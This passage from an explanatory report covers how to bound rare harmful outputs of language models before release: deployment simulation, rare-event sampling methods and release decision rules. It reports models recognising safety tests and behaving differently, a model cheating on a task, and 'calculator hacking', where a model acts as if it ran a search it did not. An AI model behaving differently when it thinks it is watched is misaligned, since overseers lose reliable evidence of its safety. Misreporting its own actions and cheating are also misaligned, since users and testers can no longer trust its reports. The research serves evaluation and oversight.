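Developers with an existing product can reduce the mismatch by reusing conversations from it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this for its GPT-5 series. The researchers took conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying information, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next response. An automated judge then checked the responses for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After release, the researchers ran the same checks on real traffic to see whether their forecasts were right. In total, they analyzed about 1.3 million conversations.

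Across three releases, the forecasts were strongly correlated with the actual rates (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). When the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast had the right direction 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a test made of prompts that had caused trouble for earlier models. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

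The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in the forecast for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. An error of that size would turn a bound of 3 in 10,000 into 63 in 10,000. A collection of dangerous requests would also be unlikely to reveal this failure, because it happens when users ask for ordinary help.

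Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the test software and the live product. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, which includes the effect of changes in what users asked. An error of that size would raise the bound in the running example only to 7.5 in 10,000, which is encouraging for a developer who replaces one chatbot with a similar one. But 2.5 is the largest error they observed for 20 kinds of misbehavior in one release, so it can't serve as a guaranteed value of w. A new tool or a new group of customers could change the inputs much more.

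The method is harder to apply to agents, whose actions depend on files, websites and other software. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. They then showed a judge model a real record and a simulated one and asked which was real. At first, the judge chose the simulated record only 11.6% of the time. After they gave the imitating model the original record, a copy of the code and other information, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

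Outside researchers usually have no access to a company's traffic, so Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. Estimates of how often a chatbot misbehaves were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. Old public conversations therefore seem good enough for a rough estimate, though the comparison covered only OpenAI's models.

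A test with realistic inputs still needs to be large. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of containing the failure.

### When a system recognizes a test

Matching the inputs is not enough if the system can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. It then has two harm rates, one for conversations it takes to be tests and one for conversations it takes to be real. If it recognizes every test run, the likelihood of the clean record depends only on the harm rate in tests. Bayes' rule then multiplies the probability of each possible harm rate in real use by the same number, so 10,000 clean runs leave those probabilities unchanged.

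This happens under every prior in which the two rates are unrelated. An assessor can assume a relationship, for example that the rate in real use is at most five times the rate in tests, but nothing in the clean record supports that assumption. A confidence bound doesn't help, since it applies to the rate in tests. More runs don't help either. Kaur notes that if a system adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is in a test, all the results together can reveal only what that strategy reveals.

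If the system recognizes a share g of the test runs as tests, the remaining runs still provide evidence. The harm rate in testing is at least (1 − g) times the rate in conversations the system takes to be real, so a bound of B on the test rate gives a bound of B/(1 − g) on the rate in those conversations. With g = 50%, the bound in the running example doubles to 6 in 10,000. With g = 99%, it rises to 3%. The calculation assumes that the unrecognized runs are otherwise typical.

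Current models are good at recognizing tests when asked to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 records from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They measured how often a model ranked a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest in its family.

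Williams and colleagues found an even clearer separation with OpenAI's usual tests. When they asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own records, it labeled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It often relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. Chow (2026) also reports, in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

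These results show that models can recognize tests, but not whether they act on that recognition. A model that answers correctly when asked whether it is being tested may never consider the question otherwise. In the formula, g should count only the runs in which recognizing the test would change the outcome, so setting g to 98.9% would give a worst case.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 5 largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this had only modest effects on its behavior so far. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also describes an outside evaluator who declined to issue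 an assessment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation.

A small experiment suggests the effect may be growing. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the researcher peralice gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line that called it part of a benchmark. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. If recognizing a test lowered the rate of some other harm by the same factor as Fable 5.2's cheating, a bound of 3 in 10,000 from such a test would correspond to about 15 in 10,000 in use. The researcher calls the result very tentative, and there is no particular reason to expect the same factor for other harms.

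Anthropic also found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the records from its automated behavior audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no indication of how those choices changed. An assessor needs to know this. As Li and colleagues note, a model that recognizes a test may behave better, or it may behave worse because it concludes that its actions have no real consequences.

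Testers can't rely on a model's output to show that it has recognized a test. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 did not always verbalize such awareness, and the company's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

Tests built from real traffic are probably the best current practical remedy. Williams and colleagues found that, on each of three measures of test awareness, the rate in simulated deployments was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real traffic. Testers can also add or remove signs of a test and compare the results, as peralice did. But if the harm is so rare that both versions come out clean, the comparison has the same weakness as any other clean test.

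### Changes after approval

A test result applies to the system as it was during the test. After release, developers edit the system's instructions, connect it to new tools and correct faults, and users find new things to do with it. Williams and colleagues found that for a typical kind of misbehavior, the rate varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next. They suspect that updates to the system's instructions explain part of this variation. Littlewood and Strigini argued that correcting a fault can introduce a worse one, and that the only way to gain confidence in the corrected software seems to be to run it for a long time.

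Deliberate changes are even harder to guard against. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that no test before deployment can by itself bound harmful behavior that begins only after approval.

Developers can get evidence about such changes by checking outputs in use. If the developer draws 10,000 of the million uses at random and a judge finds no harm in any of them, the rule of three again gives a bound of 3 in 10,000. This bound applies to the period sampled and the inputs users sent, so the developer doesn't need to estimate w. Sampling also avoids the problem of recognized tests, as long as the system can't tell which uses the developer will check. But the evidence arrives only after users have been exposed to the system, so a developer who relies on it has to start with a deployment small enough that the failures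 would be tolerable.

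## Use more than the count of failures

A count of failures treats all clean runs alike, although the model may have come much closer to a harmful output in some runs than in others. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token and draws one at random. A tester who records these probabilities can see how likely the model was to write something else.

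Suppose a failure is any response that contains one forbidden token. The tester adds up the probabilities the model assigned to that token at each position in a response, stopping once the token appears. The average of these sums over many runs estimates the chance that a response contains the token. If the token had a probability of about 1 in 100 million at each of 50 positions, the estimate is about 1 in 2 million, and the tester gets it without seeing a failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) used this calculation to find the true probability of events as rare as 1 in a billion. For the rarest events reported in GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters, the standard error was below 1%.

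Most harms are harder to handle because nobody can list all the harmful texts. GPT-2 Small can write about 10^47 different responses of only ten tokens. To get below the 3/n limit, a tester therefore has to sample differently or assume something about the unseen outputs.

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton posed a simple version of the problem for language models in 2024. They drew random inputs for small models that always output the most probable next token, and estimated how often a model would output a given target token. Later researchers studied whole responses and more realistic prompts.

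### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Jones and colleagues measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to that query shows the harmful behavior. Most of the risk in a deployment often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so they forecast how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries.

Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that at high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should fall linearly with that score. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

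Because the line is straight, every tenfold increase in queries divides −ln p for the riskiest query by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 1 in 10,000. The exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 again gives an exponent of 2.67, so the forecast for the riskiest query in 10,000 is about 1 in 460. For the riskiest in 100,000, it is about 1 in 60.

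The researchers tested the method on two Claude models and their base models, using 100,000 generated queries about each of 19 dangerous substances. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries, then forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of a factor of about 250. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method.

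They also forecast the chance that at least one response in the whole deployment would be harmful. Forecasts made from 1,000 queries for deployments of up to 500,000 were off by a factor of 20 on average. With an error that large, if the forecast is 1%, the true chance could be anywhere from 0.05% to 20%.

These tests counted only one fixed harmful sentence per substance, because its elicitation probability can be computed from the model's token probabilities without sampling. In a smaller but more realistic experiment, the researchers drew 100 or more responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each query and checked them for a relevant keyword. The forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by a factor of only about 1.5, though the experiment covered just 10,000 queries. Errors were about as small in a test of whether some system prompt would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a power-seeking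 or similar answer to a multiple-choice question, even when none had done so in the smaller sample.

A tester can check the straight-line assumption by fitting the line to a tenth of the test queries and forecasting the highest value among the rest. If the points curve or this forecast fails, the longer forecast is suspect. But the check can't reveal a dangerous kind of query too rare to appear in the test. Jones and colleagues also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they give no margin of error for individual forecasts.

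### Reweighting samples from a less safe model

The tail forecast needs an elicitation probability for each query, and measuring a low one by plain sampling takes thousands of responses. Angell and colleagues reduce this number with importance sampling. They draw responses from an altered version of the model that produces harmful outputs more often. To correct for the alteration, they weight each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

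Suppose the original model responds harmfully to a prompt 1 time in 10,000, and the altered model does so 20% of the time. If the alteration makes every harmful response 2,000 times as likely, each gets a weight of 1/2,000. A sample of 1,000 responses from the altered model contains about 200 harmful ones, so the estimate of the original model's rate is 200 × (1/2,000)/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 1,000 from the original model would have a 90% chance of containing no harmful responses.

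The estimate is right on average whenever the altered model can produce every harmful response that the original can, but any single estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the original model also has a second kind of harmful response, with a probability of 3 in 10,000, which the altered model produces only once in 100,000 tries. This brings the true rate to 4 in 10,000. About 99% of samples of 1,000 will contain none of the second kind and give an estimate near 1 in 10,000. In the other 1%, a single response with a weight of 30 will push the estimate to about 3%. Most testers would therefore get an estimate that is four times too low and be unable to tell from their data.

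Angell and colleagues tested the method on the five small open models and 313 harmful questions from their repeated-sampling experiment. Its estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples, but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues left out questions for which the 10,000 plain samples contained no harmful response, so the comparison doesn't show how accurate the method is for probabilities much below 1 in 10,000.

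Yang and colleagues tested importance sampling on much rarer events. They trained the altered model to make the event more likely while staying close to the original. They mostly estimated how often a given token would appear in a response from GPT-2 Small or the 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, so that they could compare their estimates with exact answers. For probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even when training was counted. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of the estimates for GPT-2 were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

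These results show that importance sampling can work at very low probabilities, but a token is much easier to define and aim for than a harmful response. Yang and colleagues also warn that the observed weights can't show that the altered model covers every path to the event, because any path it misses won't appear in the sample. A few very large weights, or estimates that vary widely between repetitions, suggest that the result is unreliable. Stable estimates are weaker evidence that it is reliable, so a tester should repeat the calculation with a model altered in a different way.

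An estimate for one prompt may also be a poor guide to the risk from a similar prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the questions in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more likely to elicit harm. Some rewordings changed the estimated probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For one question to Qwen 2.5 7B, the estimate was zero for the original wording and 14% for the riskiest rewording.

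They combined the individual estimates to cover a population of prompts. They used a random 30% of the 7,725 reworded questions to predict how likely the other 70% were to include a question above a given level of risk, and the predictions were close. This was easier than forecasting a deployment, because the second group was only about twice as large as the first and contained other wordings of many of the same questions.

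### Following the most promising partial responses

Another way to use fewer samples is to sample only from the original model but concentrate on responses that seem to be heading toward harm. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) adapt a method from physics simulations. They generate many responses in parallel, periodically group the unfinished ones by how risky they look, and copy or discard responses so that each group has about the same number.

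The weights keep the estimate unbiased. Suppose a tester starts 100 responses with a weight of 0.01 each, and after a few tokens two of them look risky. The tester copies the two risky beginnings until there are 50, which split their total weight of 0.02 into 0.0004 each. The tester also keeps 50 of the ordinary ones, which split the remaining 0.98 into 0.0196 each. If five of the risky responses turn out harmful and none of the ordinary ones do, the estimated rate is 5 × 0.0004, or 2 in 1,000.

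Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however the tester groups the responses, though good grouping makes it more precise. Their best results came from grouping by the model's internal activations early in the response and by the judge's score later, once there is enough text to judge.

The gains so far are modest. In one test, a 33-million-parameter story-writing model produced a toxic continuation about once in 80,000 tries. With 14,336 samples per estimate, the best grouping was about twice as efficient as plain sampling, and the spread between repeated estimates was larger than the probability being estimated. Grouping by the judge's score alone did worse than plain sampling. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the average estimate was within 14% to 26% of the reference value for three harmful prompts. Those failures had probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%, so an ordinary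 test would also find them.

With weighted ensembles, the tester can score the same responses again if the definition of harm broadens, because all of them come from the original model. When Liu and colleagues did this for story continuations, the better groupings gave estimates within about 2% of the reference value under the broadest definition. Importance sampling was 58% off because its altered model had been designed for the narrower definition.

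A tester can detect poor grouping by repeating the whole procedure and comparing the estimates. As with importance sampling, agreement is reassuring only if the runs reached the important failures. A harmful response whose beginning looks ordinary gets no extra copies, so all the repetitions may miss it.

### Splitting a rare event into steps

Multilevel splitting estimates a small probability as a product of larger ones that are easy to measure. For example, a probability of 1 in 10 million is the product of seven probabilities of 1 in 10. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* applies this method to Wu and Hilton's problem of how often random inputs make a model choose a given token.

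The method starts with a large set of the activations the model computes just before choosing a token, and scores each by how close the target token is to being the model's top choice. It then sets a threshold that a known share of the set passes, and replaces the rest with copies of those that passed. It changes the copies at random without letting them fall below the threshold, then repeats the process with a higher threshold. Once the target token is the top choice, the method multiplies the shares that passed at each threshold to get its estimate.

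The random changes have to produce activations that real inputs could cause. The method therefore fits a probability distribution to observed activations and favors changes that are plausible under it. If the fitted distribution is wrong in the tail, the estimate will be wrong too. The changes may also produce activations that no possible text could cause.

The tests used models with one, two and four layers, which are tiny by current standards, and events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The reference probabilities came from about 4.3 billion random inputs. An event with a probability of 1 in a billion would occur only about four times in that many inputs, so the reference probabilities for the rarest events are uncertain by about 50%. Splitting had less bias than Wu and Hilton's best activation method, which tended to overestimate the rarest events. But splitting's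 errors varied more from token to token, and it badly underestimated some events. The paper attributes these underestimates to the fitted distribution.

Comparing such methods requires a penalty for wrong estimates. A common choice is the error in the logarithm of the probability, but this is infinite when the estimate is zero, and methods that search for triggering inputs often returned zero. The paper proposes a penalty that stays finite. For a true probability q and an estimate p, it is the integral from q to p of:

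(t − q)/(t + ε)^α

The small constant ε prevents an infinite penalty at p = 0, and α controls how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. If we ignore ε, an estimate ten times too low and one ten times too high receive the same penalty when α = 1.5, but the low one's penalty is about 4.8 times as large when α = 2. The penalty is "proper", meaning that reporting your honest mean estimate minimizes your expected penalty.

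The choice of α changed which method did best. Splitting matched or beat the older method when both kinds of error were penalized equally, but the older method did better when underestimates were penalized more, because it tended to overestimate. A developer deciding whether to release a system will usually care more about underestimates, and should choose the penalty before comparing methods.

### Extrapolating from altered versions

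Importance sampling uses one altered model, whereas Pernice and Aranguri use a series of blends between the original model and an altered version that fails more often (*Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, 2026). To generate each token, they take a weighted average of the two models' next-token scores, with weight α on the original (unrelated to the α in the penalty above). They measure the failure rate at blends where failures are common enough to count, then extend the trend to α = 1, which is the original model.

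They found that once the failure rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as α rises. If a blend with α = 0.5 fails 10% of the time and one with α = 0.6 fails 1% of the time, each increase of 0.1 cuts the rate by a factor of ten. Extending the line to the original model, where α = 1, gives a forecast of 1 failure in a million.

A forecast this far from the data is sensitive to chance. Suppose the 1% came from one failure in 100 runs. If the tester had happened to see three failures instead, the forecast would have been about 1 in 4,100. Pernice and Aranguri reduce this problem by testing blends at intervals of 0.05 and fitting the line to every blend that has failures.

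One test of the method used Qwen 3 4B and harmful prompts that had produced no failures in 100 runs. The goal was to identify which of these prompts would produce at least one failure in 100,000 runs. The method matched plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer runs, and it did better than importance sampling. This shows that it can sort risky prompts from safer ones, but the 30-fold reduction in runs doesn't measure how accurate the estimated rates are.

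The tester can look for a bend in the line among the blends that did fail, but can't see one between the last of those blends and the original model. Such a bend could easily change the estimate by a factor of ten or more. The best check is to apply the method to failures common enough to measure directly in the original model.

The method could also cover a population of inputs. Pernice and Aranguri point out that each run can be a whole test procedure with a pass-or-fail result. A tester could draw a random prompt for every run and extrapolate the average failure rate, though they haven't tested this.

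### Aiming more tests at likely failures

Outside testers often see only a system's responses, but they can still choose which prompts to test again. Broadwater and Broadwater used the results of five responses per prompt to train a program that predicts from a prompt's wording and meaning whether it is likely to fail. They then ranked the prompts that had come out clean and checked the ranking against the separate run of 150 responses each.

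For Qwen 2.5 7B, 40.8% of the prompts in the top tenth of the ranking failed at least once in the longer run, compared with 16.0% of all the clean prompts. The top tenth therefore contained about a quarter of the hidden failures. For Gemma 3n E4B, it contained 18.7%. A simple rule that picked prompts similar to those that had already failed worked nearly as well for Qwen. But this kind of ranking has to be trained on some failures, so a tester who has seen none would have to use failures from an earlier system or of a milder harm.

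Targeted testing helps find failures, but if it finds none, it does little to lower the upper bound on the failure rate. Suppose a ranking made in advance puts a tenth of all inputs in a high-risk group, and the 10,000 clean runs include 1,000 from that group and 9,000 from the rest. Even if the tester proved that the high-risk group never fails, the rule of three would still give an upper bound of 3 in 9,000 for the other inputs. Those are nine tenths of the total, so the overall bound would still be 3 in 10,000. It falls only if the tester also assumes the ranking is good enough that the other inputs are safer than the high-risk ones.

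### Estimates and proven bounds

None of the methods so far gives a guaranteed upper bound that is much lower than 3/n. Nazeri and colleagues use the model's token probabilities to get a guaranteed lower bound instead. They treat the possible responses to one prompt as a tree in which each branch adds a token, and search the branches that seem most likely to lead to harm.

The probability of reaching any point in the tree is the product of the token probabilities along the way. Suppose a response can begin with three tokens that have probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.5, and the judge labels the text up to there harmful. If nothing written later can make it harmless, the harm rate for this prompt is at least 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 1 in 10,000. Each additional harmful branch raises this lower bound. If the search misses harmful branches, the bound is less useful but still valid, as long as the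 judge is right.

The upper bound still comes from ordinary samples and the Clopper-Pearson formula, so the search doesn't lower it. In one test on Llama 3.2 3B, with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, the search showed that the harm rate for a prompt was at least 4 in 10 million, while sampling gave an upper bound of 5.2%. For a prompt to Phi-4, the bounds were about 2 in 100 trillion and 26%. Both tests used a list of words to judge outputs, which is much simpler than judging real harm.

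In principle, a search could also prove an upper bound by adding up the probabilities of complete harmless responses, because the harmful rate can be at most the probability left over. But to show that the rate is below 3 in 10,000, the search would have to cover more than 99.97% of the probability, which is infeasible when a model can word its answer in so many ways.

A positive lower bound on a prompt's harm rate proves that the rate is above zero, even if every test run was clean. If users can send that prompt, an assessor must remove any prior weight on an overall harm rate of exactly zero. The developer can also reject a system whose proven lower bound is already too high.

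### What a second zero means

The methods differ in the inputs they cover and the access they need:

| Method | What it covers | Access needed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail forecast | A population of inputs | Token probabilities, or many responses per input | The straight line continues beyond the test |
| Importance sampling | One input | Model weights and token probabilities | The altered model reaches all the important failures |
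| Weighted ensemble | One input | Ability to continue partial responses; internal activations for the best results | Risky responses look different early on |
| Multilevel splitting | A population of inputs, for one target token | Internal activations | The fitted distribution is right in the tail |
| Extrapolation from blends | One input as tested | An altered version and next-token scores from both | The straight line continues to the original model |
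| Targeted retesting | A population of inputs, ranked but without rates | Responses only | Similar prompts have similar risks |
| Branch search | One input, lower bound only | Token probabilities; internal activations to guide the search | None beyond a correct judge |

An improved method can also find no failures, and that result needs as much care as the original count of zero. If the branch search finds no harmful branch, one may still exist. The tail forecast needs some queries with elicitation probabilities above zero, so Jones and colleagues drew up to 500 responses per query when they had too few such queries. If fewer than two blends show any failures, Pernice and Aranguri's method returns a default of 1 in a million, which is assumed rather than measured.

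Importance sampling can bound the harm rate even when every sample is clean. Suppose each harmful response is at most W times as likely under the original model as under the altered one. The original model's harm rate is then at most W times the altered model's. After k clean samples from the altered model, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3W/k on the original model's rate. If the alteration made every harmful response at least 2,000 times as likely, W would be 1/2,000, and 500 clean samples would give a bound of 3 in a million.

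W is hard to establish because it has to hold for harmful responses that nobody has seen. A tester can guarantee that W is at most 2 by drawing half of the samples from the original model, since every response is then at least half as likely as before. But the bound is then 6/k, which is worse than the bound from testing the original model k times. The large gain therefore depends on knowing that the alteration works for every kind of harmful response.

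An ordinary clean test can't distinguish a small risk on every prompt from a few prompts that always fail, but methods that measure the risk of individual prompts sometimes can. If every prompt has a 1 in 100,000 risk of failure, an accurate estimate for almost any prompt will reveal it. If 1 prompt in 100,000 always fails and the rest never do, a test of 10,000 random prompts will probably miss the failing ones, and then even accurate estimates for the tested prompts will all be zero. In that case, only testing more prompts or making an assumption about the untested ones can help.

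### Replacing a prior with a model of the tail

After a clean test, the relative probabilities of very low rates still depend mostly on the prior. The tail forecast and the extrapolation from blends replace the prior with a straight line fitted to measurements. This is an improvement because the tester can check the line against data and see whether similar forecasts were right. But beyond the data, the line is an assumption, as the prior was, and a clean test still can't show whether it is correct there.

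Splitting makes a similar replacement with its fitted distribution of activations. Importance sampling and weighted ensembles give estimates that are right on average without a prior or a tail model. But an assessor needs some reason to believe that the sampling reached the important failures before trusting a single low estimate.

An assessor can also use one of these estimates to build a prior. Suppose a forecast based on separate prompts puts the harm rate at 1 in 100,000, and past forecasts were sometimes off by a factor of 20. A crude prior might give a 50% chance to 1 in 100,000, 25% to 1 in 5,000 and 25% to 1 in 2 million. After 10,000 clean runs, the chance that the rate is 1 in 5,000 falls to 4.6%, so the 95% credible bound is 1 in 100,000. The clean runs alone would give a bound of 3 in 10,000.

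The expected number of failures in the million uses is still about 16, and more than half of that comes from the possibility that the forecast was 20 times too low. Another 10,000 clean runs would reduce the chance of that error to 0.7% and the expected number of failures to about 8.

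## Decide how many clean runs are enough and report the result

A developer with a bound or a forecast still has to decide whether to release the system or keep testing. The decision depends on what harm rate would be unacceptable, and on how much worse it is to release a bad system than to delay a good one.

### Weigh a wrong release against a needless delay

Kaur treats the decision as a choice between two harm rates, an unacceptable one (p₁) and an acceptable one (p₀). For n independent clean trials, the likelihood ratio is:

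Λ = [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]^n

The closer Λ is to zero, the more strongly the clean series favors the acceptable rate. The prior odds are the probability of the unacceptable rate divided by the probability of the acceptable one. Multiplying them by Λ gives the odds after the test.

Let L be the cost of releasing a system with the unacceptable rate, divided by the cost of needlessly delaying one with the acceptable rate. If a needless delay costs 1, releasing has an expected cost of L times the probability of the unacceptable rate. Delaying has an expected cost equal to the probability of the acceptable rate. Releasing is therefore the cheaper choice when the odds after the test are at most 1/L, which means that Λ must be no higher than:

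τ = 1/(L × prior odds)

Setting Λ equal to τ and solving for n gives the number of clean runs needed:

n = ln τ / ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)] ≈ −ln τ/(p₁ − p₀)

In Kaur's example, a regulator considers a wrong release 100 times as bad as a delay and starts from even odds, so τ is 0.01. The acceptable rate is half the unacceptable rate.

| Unacceptable rate | Acceptable rate | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
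| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 92,097 |

The 10,000 clean runs in the running example are enough for the first two rows but not the third. The third row compares an unacceptable rate of 1 in 10,000 with an acceptable rate of 1 in 20,000. Λ is then 0.61, which lowers the probability of the unacceptable rate only from 50% to 38%. At that probability, releasing the system has an expected loss of 38, compared with 0.62 for delaying it.

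### How the requirement changes with its inputs

The formula needs an acceptable rate, a cost ratio and prior odds, and the developer has to get all of them from somewhere other than the test. Changing one at a time in the last row of the table gives these requirements:

| Change | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| None | 92,000 |
| Acceptable rate is zero | 46,000 |
| Acceptable rate is a tenth of the unacceptable one | 51,000 |
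| Acceptable rate is nine tenths of the unacceptable one | 460,000 |
| A wrong release costs 1,000 times as much as a delay | 138,000 |
| Prior probability of the unacceptable rate is 90% | 136,000 |
| Prior probability of the unacceptable rate is 10% | 48,000 |
| Prior probability of the unacceptable rate is 1% | 200 |

The choice of acceptable rate matters because the closer it is to the unacceptable rate, the harder it is to tell the two apart. Kaur uses half the unacceptable rate because safety reports most often claim a 50% improvement, but that is no reason to think users or regulators would accept that rate. If the acceptable rate is zero, the number of runs required is the same as for a 99% confidence bound of 1 in 10,000.

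Because n grows only with the logarithm of the cost ratio, making a wrong release ten times as costly makes the test only 50% longer. The prior odds enter the formula in the same way, but a confident developer can use them to avoid testing. If the probability of the unacceptable rate is already below 1 in 101, the formula requires no clean runs before release. A regulator should therefore not let the developer alone choose the prior odds.

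Assuming that only two rates are possible also affects the number of clean runs needed. Suppose the assessor instead spreads a prior over all rates and releases the system once the probability of a rate above 1 in 10,000 falls to 1 in 101. This takes about 46,000 clean runs with the uniform prior, 33,000 with the Jeffreys prior and 15,000 with the log-uniform prior that starts at 1 in a billion. The uniform prior starts with a 99.99% chance that the rate is unacceptable, yet it requires only half as many runs as Kaur's even odds. This is because most of its unacceptable rates are high enough for a short test to rule out, while Kaur's two rates are so close together that it takes more runs to distinguish them.

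Some harms are too rare to assess with a test of practical size. Kaur calculates that if the unacceptable rate is below 1.4 in 100,000 and the acceptable rate is half that, even 100,000 clean trials would not halve the odds that the system has the unacceptable rate rather than the acceptable one. Kaur recommends that developers say so and rely on other evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

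Three independent failed red-teaming campaigns are enough to bring the likelihood ratio below τ = 0.01 if, as in Kaur's invented example, a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous system and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If those rates are 90% and 85%, even five failed campaigns only bring the ratio down to 0.13. A tester can measure the success rate against a dangerous system by running the campaign on a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur finds that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often the campaign succeeds against them. The success rate against an acceptable system is harder to estimate because it requires a system that everyone agrees is acceptable.

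### When a clean series outweighs a single failure

People often assume that one failure must be stronger evidence than any number of clean runs. In Kaur's framework, this depends on the rates the assessor is comparing. A failed trial multiplies the odds of the unacceptable rate by p₁/p₀, which is 2 when the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one. The other n − 1 trials were clean and reduce the odds. For a test of 10,000 runs:

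| Unacceptable rate, compared with half that rate | Λ if all runs are clean | Λ if one run fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0067 | 0.013 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.61 | 1.21 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.95 | 1.90 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.995 | 1.99 |

When the unacceptable rate is 1 in 1,000,000, a clean series leaves the odds almost unchanged and a single failure doubles them. When it is 1 in 1,000, a clean series divides the odds by about 150, and a series with one failure still divides them by about 74, because a system with the unacceptable rate should have failed about ten times.

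A clean series and a single failure are equally strong evidence when the unacceptable rate is about ln(2)/n, or 1 in 14,400 here. At twice that rate, 1 in 7,200, a single failure favors neither hypothesis. Only between those two rates is the clean series stronger evidence than a failure that favors the unacceptable rate. Kaur correctly reports that for a benchmark of 520 prompts and an unacceptable rate of 1 in 100, a clean result provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. But both results favor the acceptable rate in that case, so the figure doesn't mean that clean runs cancel out a failure.

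A failure can also show that the system is able to produce a certain output, which clean runs can't settle. Suppose a tester reproduces a harmful output with a method that has a 5% chance of a false positive. That finding is 20 times as likely if the system has the ability as if it lacks it, while a clean series is almost equally likely in both cases when the output is rare. Kaur warns against putting this factor of 20 next to the ratios in the table, because those ratios concern different hypotheses. For outputs such as weapon instructions, the ability may matter more than the average rate.

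### When to use the posterior mean and when to use an upper bound

If every harmful output does the same amount of damage, the expected damage is the number of uses × the damage per harmful output × the posterior mean of the harm rate. No other feature of the posterior affects it. If each failure in the running example costs $1,000 to fix, the expected cost over the million uses is about $100,000 under the uniform prior and $50,000 under the Jeffreys prior. A developer can compare these figures with the expected benefit of release.

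The mean number of failures isn't enough if damage rises faster than the failure count. If the first failure would end the product, the developer needs to know the chance of at least one failure.

A regulator who sets a maximum harm rate has good reason to ask for an upper bound, because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. A developer who tests less gets a higher bound, and the regulator doesn't have to accept the developer's prior. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical answers, applied this kind of rule to a score for harmful advice. Its registered plan required the upper end of each model's 95% interval to be no higher than 0.5. DeepSeek's average score was 0.48, but its interval extended to 0.58, so the model failed.

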